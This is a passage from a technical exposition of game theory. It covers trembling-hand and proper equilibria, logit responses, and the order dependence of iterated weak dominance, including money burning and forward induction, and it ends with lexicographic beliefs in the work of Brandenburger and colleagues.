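In other games, noise of this kind removes weakly dominated strategies altogether. In the earlier game, both players get 1 if both choose L rather than R, and nothing otherwise. R never gives a higher payoff than L, so a logit player chooses L at least half the time. The other player's expected payoff is therefore at least 0.5 lower from R than from L. The odds of R against L are at most exp(−λ/2), which approaches zero as precision grows.

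The threat to fight in the entry game fails in the same way. Planning to fight is never better for the incumbent than planning to accommodate, so a logit incumbent plans to fight at most half the time. The entrant then expects at least as much from entering as the $1 million it gets by staying out, so it enters at least half the time. Planning to fight therefore costs the incumbent at least $1 million on average, and the probability that it plans to fight goes to zero as precision rises.

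Exposed survives because it hurts Row only when Column makes a mistake that also hurts Column, and such mistakes disappear as precision increases. Entry is no longer a mistake once the incumbent's threat has become unreliable. A weakly dominated strategy is therefore much more vulnerable to smooth noise if the other players have their own reasons to take the action against which it does worse.

### Empirical equilibrium and the cost of care

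The logit formula is only one description of noisy choice. Velez and Brown call a Nash equilibrium an empirical equilibrium if it is a limit of behaviour in which players use one action more often than another only if the first has a higher expected payoff. This condition restricts which action Row plays more often, but not how strongly Row reacts to a small difference in expected payoff, so Exposed can keep a probability of up to one half.

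It also treats the game with Bold, Neutral and Harmful differently from Myerson's test. Near the equilibrium in which both play Neutral, Harmful can't be more common than Bold, but its probability needn't be as small as ε times Bold's. This equilibrium therefore survives if c is above 1. If c is 100,000, one slip to Harmful for every 100,000 slips to Bold is enough to deter a player from choosing Bold. Velez and Brown don't expect behaviour to change abruptly at c = 1, but they find it reasonable for players to worry more about Harmful when c is large. For every positive c, perfect equilibrium keeps the Neutral outcome and proper equilibrium rejects it.

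One reason players react weakly to small losses is that avoiding mistakes takes effort. *Control Costs* (van Damme, 1987) studies a model in which players need more effort to control their actions better. The effort needed to make an action less likely rises without limit as its probability approaches zero. A player therefore never eliminates a mistake completely, and spends little effort on avoiding one that does little harm.

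A simple cost function shows the effect. Suppose each player pays −k × ln(probability) for each action, where k is a small positive number and ln is the natural logarithm. Row reduces p until further care would cost more than it saves, and Column does the same with q. This gives

k × [1/p − 1/(1 − p)] = 2q

k × [1/q − 1/(1 − q)] = 1 + 2p.

When k is small, the second equation makes q approximately k/(1 + 2p). Substituting this into the first makes k cancel out:

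1/p − 1/(1 − p) = 2/(1 + 2p).

The solution is p = (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.37. As the cost of care approaches zero, Column stops slipping, but Row still plays Exposed about 37% of the time. The corresponding limits are 50% with logit responses and zero with Selten's trembles. Slips decline in proportion to k with this cost function but exponentially in the logit model, so Row keeps more of a reason to avoid Exposed here.

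Velez and Brown prove that every empirical equilibrium is the limit of behaviour in games whose control costs shrink to zero. Their proof lets the cost function change shape as it shrinks, whereas van Damme scaled down a single function. They leave open whether his narrower version also yields every empirical equilibrium. They also prove that empirical equilibria are exactly the limits of a broad class of quantal response equilibria, in which better actions are always more likely and the players approach exact maximisation.

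The logit version misses some of these equilibria when a player has three or more actions. In Velez and Brown's example, three actions all pay 5 if everyone else plays as they should, and otherwise pay 1, 2 and 4. Playing them with probabilities 0, 0.4 and 0.6 is an empirical equilibrium. But logit players never choose the middle action more than a third of the time, because it falls short of the best action by twice as much as it beats the worst. The same limit applies to any model in which players maximise payoffs with random amounts added, provided that they never choose a worse action more often than a better one.

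Without that proviso, noise may support almost any behaviour. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, show that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any game that can be written as a table if the random errors can differ enough between actions. For example, if Row perceives a bonus for Exposed in 80% of plays, and that bonus is tiny but larger than 2q, Row plays Exposed about 80% of the time. Velez and Brown prove that every Nash equilibrium is a limit of such models as the errors vanish. Goeree and colleagues reply that applied work normally assumes independent errors with the same distribution for every action, which makes two equally good actions equally likely. Under that assumption, the probability of Exposed can't exceed one half. An analyst who uses the lower bound of one half for Safe therefore has to defend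 the assumption that the errors don't systematically favour Exposed.

### A player's own mistakes

The calculations so far have been about the *other* players' mistakes. Row's own mistakes don't affect Row's choice in the Safe/Exposed game if they are equally likely in both directions. If Row hits the wrong button with probability t, aiming for Safe is still better by (1 − 2t) × 2q, which is positive whenever t is below one half.

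This changes when one strategy is harder to carry out than another. That is why Ann, who errs 2% of the time, did better to hand her job to Bob, who errs 1% of the time, although doing it correctly herself weakly dominates handing it over. The dominating strategy has two steps, keeping the job and then doing it correctly, and Ann can't guarantee the second. If she keeps the job, she can only choose an attempt that succeeds 98% of the time, and that doesn't dominate handing the job to Bob.

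The problem remains however small the errors are. If Ann errs with probability 2t and Bob with probability t, handing over is better by t for every positive t. Handing over is therefore part of a perfect equilibrium when the errors apply to separate moves. When they apply to whole plans, Ann's chance of ending up with an unintended plan is the same whichever plan she aims for, so that chance gives her no reason to hand over.

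Specialists overlooked this for some time. John Harsanyi and Selten wrote that perfect equilibria avoid dominated strategies, and cited Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens for the point. In 1995 Mertens remarked that all four "should have known better". Blume and Meier, who use the delegation example, quote his remark.

Mertens also devised a game in which the problem is unavoidable. Two players vote secretly on which of them will do an effortless task, and both get 1 if it is done correctly and 0 otherwise. If they vote for the same person, that person does it. If each votes for themselves, one of them is chosen at random and doesn't learn that there was a tie. If each votes for the other, an outsider who never makes mistakes does the task.

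Voting for yourself and then doing the task correctly is the only admissible strategy. If the other player also votes for themselves, your vote gives you a chance of taking over a task that they might get wrong. If they vote for you, either vote leads to a correct result. Now suppose both players can make mistakes when doing the task, and your error rate is at least as high as the other player's. If they vote for themselves, voting for them is at least as good as letting chance decide who does the task. If they vote for you, voting for them is strictly better because it brings in the infallible outsider. At least one player has an error rate at least as high as the other's, so at least one votes for the other. Every perfect equilibrium with trembles on separate moves therefore contains a weakly dominated strategy.

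This result depends on both players agreeing about who is more likely to err. Van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium, from 1984, drops that requirement. Each player allows for all the mistakes others have made or might still make, but assumes they will make none themselves in future. Ann then keeps the job, both voters vote for themselves, and nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy.

This overconfidence can be harmful even when no other player is involved. In an example from Blume and Meier, a player can take a payoff of 1 immediately or go on to a second step, where the right move gives 1 and the wrong one gives 0. Quasi-perfect equilibrium permits going on, because the player expects to make the right move. But going on cannot give more than 1, and any chance of a slip makes it worse than taking the 1 immediately.

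Blume and Meier propose that players should allow for their own future mistakes but treat them as infinitely less likely than everyone else's combined mistakes. They call the result perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium and prove that one exists in every finite game in which players remember what they knew and did. The lone player takes the sure payoff, because even an infinitely unlikely slip breaks the tie. Ann keeps the job, because Bob's possible mistake outweighs hers. Nobody uses a strategy that is weakly dominated, either as a whole plan or move by move.

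Perfect and quasi-perfect equilibria coincide for almost all payoffs. The delegation example relies on Ann being exactly indifferent about who does the job well. If doing it well herself were worth 1.001 to her, she would keep the job once the errors were small enough. But if her error rate stayed twice Bob's, his would have to fall below about one in a thousand. At the original rates of 2% for Ann and 1% for Bob, handing the job over still pays 0.99, against about 0.981 for keeping it.

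If Ann knows her error rate, she has no good reason to ignore it for the sake of admissibility. Quasi-perfect equilibrium restores the rule against weakly dominated strategies by giving her a belief that may be false. An adviser would do better to include the actual error rates in the payoffs, and then handing over is no longer dominated.

### Linked mistakes and impossible ones

Selten also assumed that mistakes occur independently. Suppose Row's risky strategy loses only if two opponents make a mistake at the same time, and each makes one in a thousand plays. If the mistakes are independent, they coincide once in a million plays. If they have the same cause, they may coincide once in a thousand, which makes the safe strategy's advantage a thousand times larger. But if one opponent's mistake sets off an alarm that stops the other, the mistakes never coincide, and the two strategies remain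 tied even though each opponent makes mistakes.

The one-line proof also requires the others' mistakes to be equally likely whichever strategy the player chooses. Suppose an entrant that means to stay out enters by mistake 5% of the time if the incumbent plans to accommodate, but only 1% of the time if it plans to fight, because visible preparations for a price war keep the entrant's managers alert. Planning to fight earns the incumbent 0.99 × 5 = $4.95 million on average, while planning to accommodate earns 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 2 = $4.85 million. Planning to fight is weakly dominated, but it earns $100,000 more because it makes mistaken entry less likely.

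Players can coordinate their intended moves and still make mistakes independently. In *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games*, Marchesi and Gatti (2021) consider a mediator who privately recommends a move to each player before each of that player's moves. The recommendations can be coordinated, but at each decision the player may fail to follow the recommendation, independently of any other mistakes. Marchesi and Gatti define a version of perfect equilibrium for this setting and show that such an equilibrium always exists.

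Even a small doubt about whether others can coordinate may change a prediction. Van Damme describes a three-player game whose only subgame-perfect equilibrium gives each player 5. If the third player thinks there is a tiny chance that the other two share a signal that lets them coordinate, an unexpected move looks like evidence that they do. The third player's response can then support an outcome that gives the players 4, 4 and 8. Van Damme concludes that when a model is incomplete, an analyst can't tell which equilibria will hold without knowing what the model leaves out.

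Some mistakes are practically impossible. A firm may set the wrong price by accident, but it doesn't accidentally obtain a licence, build a factory and hire a workforce. If accidental entry has probability zero, trembles give the incumbent no reason to drop its threat, however often the entrant makes other kinds of mistake. The incumbent then has a reason to drop it only if the entrant might enter on purpose.

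## Why repeated elimination depends on the order

The argument from mistakes applies to the original game, where every action has some chance of occurring. In iterated weak dominance, the analyst compares strategies again in the smaller game left after each deletion. If several strategies could be deleted at the same stage, the definition doesn't specify which to delete first, and the choice can change which strategies remain at the end.

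### Why strict dominance avoids the problem

Repeated deletion of *strictly* dominated strategies gives the same answer in any order. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011) illustrates the procedure with two vendors who each choose one of eleven spots in a row. One customer stands at each spot and buys from the nearer vendor, and a customer halfway between them counts as half for each. Spot 2 attracts more customers than spot 1 wherever the rival stands, so spot 1 is deleted. At first spot 3 doesn't dominate spot 2, because against a rival at spot 1 it attracts 9.5 customers and spot 2 attracts 10. Once spot 1 is deleted, spot 3 always attracts more customers than spot 2. The same happens from the other end, and after five rounds only the middle spot remains.

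The order makes no difference when the eliminated strategies are strictly dominated. Such a strategy does worse than some other strategy whatever the other players do, so it still does worse after some of their strategies are removed. The strategy that dominates it may also be removed, but only if a third strategy dominates that one, and the third then dominates the first as well. In any finite game, every order of elimination therefore leaves the same strategies. Apt adds that the reduced game has the same Nash equilibria as the original.

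In infinite games, the order of elimination can matter even when only strictly dominated strategies are deleted. Suppose each player names a whole number and earns that number. A higher number strictly dominates every choice, so deleting everything above zero in one step is allowed, and it leaves only zero, the worst choice.

Weak dominance doesn't always carry over to smaller games. One strategy may weakly dominate another only because it does better against a single opposing strategy, and the dominance disappears if that opposing strategy is eliminated. The lecture notes *Weak Dominance and Never Best Responses* identify this as the reason the proof of order independence fails.

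### Two orders, two predictions

In the Safe/Exposed game, the result depends on the order of elimination. Safe beats Exposed only against Slip, which Usual strictly dominates. If the analyst deletes Exposed and then Slip, only Safe and Usual remain, and Column gets 2. If the analyst deletes Slip first, Safe and Exposed tie, the deletion stops, and Column may get anything from 2 to 3. Trembles are a reason to delete Exposed first, because they give Slip a small positive probability when Row compares Safe with Exposed.

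In other games trembles don't favour either order. Suppose Row has three strategies and Column has two:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Middle weakly dominates both Top and Bottom. Column has no dominated strategy at the start, because Left is better against Top, Right is better against Bottom, and the two tie against Middle.

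The rules allow the analyst to delete either Top or Bottom first. If the analyst deletes Top, Right weakly dominates Left in the remaining game, and deleting Left leaves only outcomes that give 2 to Row and 1 to Column. If the analyst deletes Bottom instead, Left weakly dominates Right, and deleting Right leaves only outcomes that give 1 to each player, so Row gets half as much as under the first order.

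The first order also leaves Bottom in the game, although Bottom was weakly dominated at the start. Middle beats Bottom only against Left, which this order has already eliminated.

### The same game with mistakes

Now suppose that both players sometimes err. By the argument from mistakes, Row aims for Middle, which justifies deleting Top and Bottom.

Let t be the probability that Row slips to Top and b the probability that Row slips to Bottom. Column then expects 1 − b from Left and 1 − t from Right, so Left is better if t is larger and Right is better if b is larger. With t at 0.01 and b at 0.008, Left is ahead by 0.002, and swapping the two numbers puts Right ahead by the same amount. Both Middle with Left and Middle with Right are therefore perfect equilibria. A difference of 0.002 in Column's expected payoff determines whether Row gets about 1 or about 2.

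After deleting Top, the analyst compares Left and Right as though slips to Top were impossible but slips to Bottom could still happen. Deleting Bottom first reverses this assumption. By choosing an order, the analyst therefore assumes that one mistake is likelier than the other, and nothing in the payoff table supports either assumption over the other.

Myerson's idea that more harmful mistakes are much rarer doesn't rule out either outcome, because both are proper equilibria. If Column plays Left, slipping to Top barely lowers Row's payoff, while slipping to Bottom lowers it by about 1. Slips to Top are then more common, which makes Left the better choice for Column. If Column plays Right, slipping to Bottom is the less harmful mistake, and the same reasoning supports Right.

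With logit responses, even the first deletion can remove a strategy that is played often. At precision 20, there is one equilibrium in which Column nearly always plays Left and Row plays Top almost half the time, because Top then lowers Row's payoff very little. In another, Column nearly always plays Right and Row plays Bottom almost half the time.

A hidden assumption about mistakes can matter even in a game that allows only one order of deletion. This is a smaller version of an example from Koriyama and Núñez (2013), in *Hybrid Procedures*:

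| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **Down** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

Left strictly dominates Centre, and no other strategy is dominated at first. Once Centre is removed, Down weakly dominates Up. Once Up is also removed, Column prefers Left to Right, so the procedure ends with Down and Left.

But if Column aims for Left and sometimes slips, Up is better than Down whenever slips to Centre are more common than slips to Right. Against Down, slipping to Centre lowers Column's payoff by 2, and slipping to Right lowers it by 3. If the more harmful slips are much rarer, Row should switch to Up, so Down with Left is not a proper equilibrium. Deleting Centre first amounts to assuming that Column might slip to Right but never to Centre, even though slipping to Centre is less harmful.

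### Equilibria that deletion removes

Repeated deletion can also remove equilibria. Apt starts from matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, the first player gets 1 and the second gets −1. If they don't, the first gets −1 and the second gets 1. Apt then gives each player a third option, Edge. If either player chooses it, both get −1.

Both players choosing Edge is an equilibrium, because no reply to Edge gives more than −1, and it is the only equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Heads and tails each weakly dominate Edge, so elimination removes Edge for both players. This leaves ordinary matching pennies, which has no equilibrium without randomising.

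Allowing mixed strategies makes this loss much less serious. If both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, each gets 0 on average, and this is an equilibrium both before and after the deletion. More generally, any equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original. Since every finite game has an equilibrium when players may randomise, deletion can't remove every equilibrium. The equilibrium with Edge also fails Selten's test, because any chance that the other player shows heads or tails makes Edge worse, so the argument from mistakes agrees with the deletion here.

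In the game with Bold, Neutral and Harmful, which Koriyama and Núñez use with c equal to 2, both players choosing Neutral is a perfect equilibrium. Repeated elimination rules it out by removing Harmful and then Neutral, however large c is. Even if Bold would lose 100,000 more than Neutral when the other player slips to Harmful, that loss doesn't count in the second round because Harmful has already been removed.

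Repeated elimination can lose perfect equilibria, but Koriyama and Núñez prove that at least one perfect equilibrium of the original game is also a perfect equilibrium of the reduced game, whatever the order of elimination.

### The option to burn money

The most disputed application of repeated deletion comes from *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (Ben-Porath and Dekel, 1992). In a version of its example, Clara and David separately decide whether to go to a concert or a match. If both choose the concert, Clara gets 5 and David gets 1. If both choose the match, these payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Meeting at either event is an equilibrium, and there is no reason within the game to expect one rather than the other.

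Now suppose that Clara can first destroy 2 units of her own payoff while David watches. David can't do the same. A strategy for Clara says whether she burns the 2 units and where she then goes. A strategy for David says where he goes if she burns and where he goes if she doesn't. Repeated deletion works as follows:

1. Burning and then going to the match gives Clara at most 1 − 2 = −1. Going to the match without burning gives her at least 0, so the first plan goes.
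2. If Clara burns, she must now be going to the concert. Any plan in which David answers burning with the match is therefore weakly dominated, and it goes.
3. Burning and going to the concert now guarantees Clara 5 − 2 = 3. Going to the match without burning gives her at most 1, so that plan goes.
4. If Clara doesn't burn, she must now be going to the concert too. David's plans to answer with the match go.
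5. Clara can now have 5 without burning, against 3 with burning, so she doesn't burn.

Both go to the concert and Clara keeps her 2 units. She gets her favourite outcome because she *could* have burned them.

Ben-Porath and Dekel prove a general version. Suppose one player has a single best outcome, and the other player's only best reply to her part in that outcome is their own part in it. If the first player can burn money in small enough steps, repeated deletion selects that outcome. In a game where both players get 90 from one meeting and 72 from the other, letting Clara burn only one fixed amount is not enough, whatever the amount. She could secure an average of 40 by randomising, so burning and then settling for 72 is dominated only if she burns at least 32. But burning that much leaves her at most 58, which doesn't rule out going for 72 without burning. If she can choose among many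 smaller amounts, repeated deletion does lead to 90.

The reasoning is an example of forward induction, which treats a player's past move as evidence about what that player will do next. It is plausible at step 2 if David assumes that Clara never throws away money without a purpose. Shimoji shows that extensive-form rationalizability, another procedure based on forward induction, gives the same unique outcome in these games, so the result isn't merely a quirk of weak dominance.

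Trembles don't support it, however. Suppose that both normally go to the match and that Clara burns money only by mistake. If she does burn it, David should go to the concert only if she then goes there more than five times in six, because meeting at the match is worth five times as much to him. If her two mistaken plans are equally likely, he should go to the match. The case for the match is stronger if worse mistakes are rarer. When David goes to the match, burning and joining him there leaves Clara with −1, while burning and going to the concert leaves her with −2, so the plan that Step 1 discards may well be the likelier mistake. The outcome David prefers is therefore both perfect and proper, yet the deletion removes it.

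The result also depends heavily on who has the last chance to burn money. If David can burn money after seeing what Clara did, he gets his favourite outcome instead. Ben-Porath and Dekel also consider a game in which both players can burn 1.5 units at the same time and both would get 9 by cooperating. Deletion removes only one of each player's eight strategies in this game. In one of the remaining outcomes, both players burn money and then fail to cooperate, so they get 4.5 each.

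Signalling by forgoing a sure payoff is just as fragile. Suppose Clara can take 2 instead of playing. Turning down 2 makes sense only if she hopes for 5, so repeated deletion predicts that she will turn it down and that she and David will both go to the concert. But if David can burn 2 units after she turns it down, repeated deletion predicts that she will take the 2. Ben-Porath and Dekel conclude that signalling future actions is problematic in practice. They also cite Ariel Rubinstein's observation that people don't regard some costly signals, such as burning money, as relevant to the game.

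### When the order stops mattering

One cautious response is to rely only on conclusions that hold for every order, but checking this can take an impractical amount of work. A computer can carry out any *one* order quickly, even when the dominating strategies may be mixed. However, Conitzer and Sandholm's *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance* (2005) proved that two questions are NP-complete, even with two players and payoffs of only 0 and 1: whether some order removes a given strategy, and whether some order leaves each player with a single strategy. Every known method for solving NP-complete problems can take time that grows roughly exponentially with the size of the problem. With strict dominance, one run answers both questions.

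Some of these questions are easier to answer in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *On the Complexity of Iterated Weak Dominance in Constant-Sum Games* (2011) shows that a computer can quickly decide whether some order of elimination removes a given action, but deciding whether some order leads to a given smaller game is still NP-complete.

Fortunately, many games meet a condition that makes the search unnecessary. Marx and Swinkels (1997), in *Order independence for iterated weak dominance*, call it transference of decision-maker indifference. Write u with a subscript for each player's payoff. The condition is that whenever

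uᵢ(a, s) = uᵢ(b, s),

every other player j also has uⱼ(a, s) = uⱼ(b, s). In words, if a player's choice between two strategies makes no difference to that player, it makes no difference to anyone else. Under this condition, all orders lead to the same game once the analyst renames strategies and removes duplicates. The surviving strategies may have different names, but the possible payoffs are the same.

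The entry game meets the condition. The incumbent is indifferent between fighting and accommodating only if nobody enters, and then the entrant gets the same payoff either way. The Safe/Exposed game does not meet it, because when Column plays Usual, Row's choice changes Column's payoff from 2 to 3. The game with Top, Middle and Bottom also fails, because when Row plays Middle, Column is indifferent between Left and Right, but Row gets 1 in one case and 2 in the other.

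In a working-paper version, Marx and Swinkels state that the condition holds for any generic game played over several moves, roughly one without coincidental ties between different outcomes. Ties that arise because two plans lead to the same events are harmless. But some common rules create ties between different outcomes. In an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, a losing bidder may be indifferent between bidding 3 and bidding 5, while the winner pays 2 more if the losing bid is 5.

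For games that fail the condition, Marx and Swinkels propose a more cautious rule, nice weak dominance. An analyst may delete a player's strategy b in favour of a only if, whenever that player is indifferent between the two, every other player is too. The order of deletion then never matters. In the Safe/Exposed game this rule deletes Slip but keeps Exposed. In the three-by-two game it deletes Top and Bottom and keeps both Left and Right. The rule leaves more than one possible prediction in exactly the cases where a single prediction would depend on the order.

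### Deleting everything at once

Another common response is to delete every weakly dominated strategy of every player in each round, so that only one order is possible. In the Safe/Exposed game, this removes Exposed and Slip together and leaves Safe and Usual. In the three-by-two game, it removes Top and Bottom together. Column is then indifferent and the procedure stops, so Row's payoff could still be 1 or 2.

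Simultaneous deletion treats the players symmetrically and doesn't favour one mistake over another within a round. But it is still a convention that fixes the order without explaining why the players would reason in step, and between rounds it still treats mistakes deleted earlier as impossible. *Weak Dominance and Never Best Responses* includes a game that a slower order reduces to a single outcome but simultaneous deletion does not. Whether this counts against the convention is debatable, because the slower order succeeds only by ruling out one of two mistakes before the other.

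If the game satisfies the condition of Marx and Swinkels, deleting only some of the weakly dominated strategies in each round does not change the final result, apart from duplicate strategies. Østerdal (2003), in *Iterated weak dominance and subgame dominance*, proves that after k rounds of such partial deletion, at most k further rounds lead to the same result as k rounds of deleting all weakly dominated strategies simultaneously, again apart from duplicates.

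Koriyama and Núñez prove that in two-player games, simultaneous deletion also ensures that every perfect equilibrium of the fully reduced game is a perfect equilibrium of the original. Deleting strategies one at a time doesn't guarantee this, since deleting Slip first makes Exposed look acceptable.

The guarantee fails with three players. In the earlier game with Plan A and Plan B, slipping was strictly worse for both of Row's opponents. Simultaneous deletion removes both slips in the first round and leaves Row indifferent between the plans, so Plan B is part of a perfect equilibrium of the reduced game, although independent trembles ruled it out in the original.

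### Games of perfect information

Repeated deletion is easiest to defend for games in which players move one at a time and see everything that has happened. Analysts usually solve such games by backward induction, finding the best move at each final decision, then at the decisions before those, and so on back to the start. They can imitate this by deleting, at each step, the plans that reach the decision in question and choose a worse move there. Apt and Simon (2023), in *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games*, describe the known result that in finite games where no player is indifferent between any two endings, this order of deletion leaves only the backward-induction outcome. Selten's trembles on separate moves give the same outcome, because every perfect equilibrium is subgame perfect.

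When two players have directly opposed interests, deletion can take only a few rounds. Østerdal recounts Christian Ewerhart's result that two rounds of simultaneous deletion of weakly dominated strategies solve any finite game of perfect information where either one player wins and the other loses, or they draw. If such a game has n possible outcomes instead, n − 1 rounds are enough. For chess, each round would involve an astronomically large table.

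When payoffs are tied, repeated elimination and backward induction can give different results. Apt and Simon give an infinite example in which one player claims any amount from 0 to 100. The player receives any claim below 100 automatically, but a claim of exactly 100 needs the other player's approval. The other player gets the same payoff from approving as from refusing. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the first player claims 100 and the other approves. If the other player planned to refuse, the first would have no best claim, because any claim below 100 could be raised slightly. But elimination can never remove the plan to refuse. It leaves a claim of 100 with either answer, so the first player may end up with 100 or with nothing.

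### Root dominance

Another option is to use a stricter test than weak dominance. In *Root Dominance*, Patty (2021) defines a strategy a as root-dominating b if a weakly dominates b and does strictly better whenever at least one opponent is playing a best response to a and the other opponents' play. This excludes dominance that depends only on actions nobody would choose in reply. Patty proves that, in every finite game, repeatedly deleting root-dominated strategies leaves the same strategies regardless of order. This is stronger than the result for transference of indifference, which covers only some games and allows the surviving strategies to differ.

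In the Safe/Exposed game, Column's best response to Safe is Usual. Safe and Exposed tie against Usual, so Exposed survives. In the entry game, the entrant's best response to accommodation is to enter, and accommodating then earns the incumbent $2 million more than fighting. Root dominance therefore removes the threat to fight, and staying out is eliminated next. In the three-by-two game, Left and Right are both best responses to Middle. Middle ties with Top against one and with Bottom against the other, so no strategy is eliminated.

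Logit responses also removed the threat to fight but not Exposed. Patty's justification, however, concerns a player who thinks an opponent might observe the strategy under consideration and respond to it.

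## Whether players can all be cautious and know it

Even if everyone agreed on an order of deletion, iterated weak dominance would still rest on two assumptions that seem to conflict. In round one, the analyst deletes a strategy because it does worse against some action of the opponent, assuming that a cautious player allows for every action the opponent has. In round two, the analyst assumes the player is certain that a cautious opponent won't play anything deleted in round one.

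Strict dominance avoids this conflict. A strictly dominated strategy does worse whatever the player believes, so players don't need to be cautious to reject it.

### Samuelson's contradiction

Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, a paper published in a journal the following year, asks what follows if it is common knowledge that nobody plays weakly dominated strategies. A fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. One of Samuelson's examples can be read as a game of inspection, with names in place of his letters:

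| | Trust | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Cheat** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Row gains nothing by cheating and loses 1 if Column inspects, so Comply weakly dominates Cheat. Column wants to trust Row if Row complies and inspect if Row cheats.

If Row thinks an inspection is possible, Row complies. If Column knows this, Column trusts Row. But if Row knows that Column will trust, complying and cheating give Row the same payoff, and admissibility does not rule out cheating. If Column knows that Row might cheat, inspecting becomes a sensible choice, so Row has to allow for an inspection and complies, and the argument repeats. Samuelson proves that no description of what the two players know is consistent with common knowledge of admissibility in this game.

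The proof requires each player's possible choices to include every strategy that isn't weakly dominated given what the player knows. Samuelson considers a looser requirement that allows some of these strategies to be missing, and accepts that this removes the contradiction. He rejects the looser requirement because something other than admissibility would have to explain why those strategies are missing.

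In many games the stricter requirement can be met, but the result may differ from that of repeated deletion. In the Safe/Exposed game, Column plays Usual whatever Row does. Row knows this, so Safe and Exposed tie and Row may play either. Common knowledge of admissibility therefore permits Exposed, which a single round of deletion would remove. In the entry game, the incumbent knows that the entrant will enter, so the threat to fight still fails. The game with Top, Middle and Bottom has three consistent solutions. In the first, Column plays Left and Row may play Top or Middle. In the second, Column plays Right and Row may play Middle or Bottom. In the third, Row plays Middle and Column may play Left or Right.

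Samuelson doesn't find these results surprising. Players normally avoid weakly dominated strategies because they can't be certain what others will do, whereas knowledge in his model is even stronger than a belief with probability one.

### One round of weak deletion, then strict deletion

One solution is to suppose, as Dekel and Fudenberg do in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty* (1990), that each player knows their own payoffs but has small doubts about everyone else's. They conclude that an analyst may delete all weakly dominated strategies once, and then may delete only strictly dominated ones, round by round, until none remain. Game theorists call this the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure.

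The earlier game with Up and Down shows why the weak deletions have to stop. Row gets the same payoff from both against Left but gets 1 more from Up against Centre, so Down weakly dominates Up only after Centre is deleted.

Now suppose Column might have unusual payoffs. Dekel and Fudenberg distinguish "sane" players, who have the payoffs in the table, from "crazy" ones, who are indifferent between all their strategies and so might play anything. Let both players be sane with probability 99%, and let there be a 0.5% chance that only Row is sane and a 0.5% chance that only Column is. A sane Row then believes that Column is crazy with probability 1/199. If Row expects Left from a sane Column and Centre from a crazy one, Up is better than Down by 1/199, or about 0.005. So a sane Row may well play Up, and the analyst can't delete Up.

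The same doubt doesn't give a sane Column any reason to play Centre, because Centre pays at least 2 less than Left whatever Row does. Strict dominance in later rounds is almost as secure. Suppose one strategy pays 1 less than another against every remaining strategy of the opponent. With a doubt of 1/199, the first could be the better choice only if it paid at least 198 more against a deleted strategy. For any given payoffs, a small enough doubt rules this out. But if two strategies tie against the action a player expects, even the smallest doubt can determine which is better.

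Dekel and Fudenberg prove that the combinations of strategies left by their procedure are exactly the limits of combinations that survive full iterated weak dominance in games with ever smaller doubts.

Stopping the weak deletions early changes some of the predictions from the previous section. In the entry game, the first round removes the plan to fight, and entering is then strictly better than staying out, so the threat still doesn't deter entry. But in the chain-store game with two towns, fighting in the first town survives. Once the plans to fight in the second town are gone, the second entrant does worse by staying out after a fight in the first. But if no fight happens in the first town, planning to stay out after one doesn't affect the entrant's payoff, so that plan is only weakly dominated and remains. The incumbent may therefore profit from fighting in the first town. The argument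 about burning money fails at its second step for the same reason. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Dekel and Fudenberg add that their procedure allows cooperation when this game is repeated a known number of times, which no Nash equilibrium does.

The result also requires almost every possible type of player to have *exactly* the payoffs in the table. If those payoffs may all be slightly wrong, even the first round of elimination is unreliable, because a tiny bonus for Exposed would stop Safe from dominating it.

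Doubts about payoffs are only one reason to stop after one weak round. Dekel and Fudenberg report that Tilman Börgers, whose article appeared in 1994, extended the argument to any situation in which it is *almost* common knowledge that nobody plays weakly dominated strategies. That is, everybody is nearly certain of this (gives it a probability close to one), everybody is nearly certain that everybody is nearly certain of it, and so on. The remaining doubt may be about the others' payoffs, their reasoning, or how reliably they carry out their choices. This doubt also removes Samuelson's contradiction. If Row is 99% sure that Column will trust, the other 1% is a reason to comply, and if Column is 99% sure that Row will comply, Column has good reason to trust.

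### Ranked beliefs

Defenders of full iterated weak dominance need more than this. They need Row to be certain, in some sense, that Column will trust, and still to take inspection into account. In 1991 Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel proposed a theory of choice that makes this possible. A player has a ranked list of beliefs instead of a single one, and compares strategies by their expected payoffs under the top belief. If two strategies tie, the player compares them under the next belief, and so on down the list. Theorists call the list a lexicographic belief because dictionaries order words in the same way, letter by letter. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, by the same three economists, applies the idea to refinements of Nash equilibrium.

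In the inspection game, suppose Row's top belief is that Column will certainly trust, and Row's second belief is that Column will certainly inspect. Complying gives Row 1 under both beliefs, while cheating gives 1 under the top belief and 0 under the second, so Row complies. Row treats an inspection as infinitely less likely than trust, but doesn't rule it out. Column can likewise treat cheating as infinitely less likely than compliance, and trusts. With these beliefs, each player can expect the other to behave sensibly and still have a reason to be cautious.

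Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008), in *Admissibility in Games*, use such beliefs to justify repeated deletion. They call a player rational if her list leaves nothing out and her strategy is best according to that list. She *assumes* that an opponent is rational if she regards every case in which he is rational as infinitely more likely than any case in which he isn't. She may also assume that he assumes she is rational, and so on for any number of levels. Brandenburger and colleagues prove that if the players are rational and there are m levels of assumption, the strategies they can play are exactly those that survive m + 1 rounds of simultaneous deletion.

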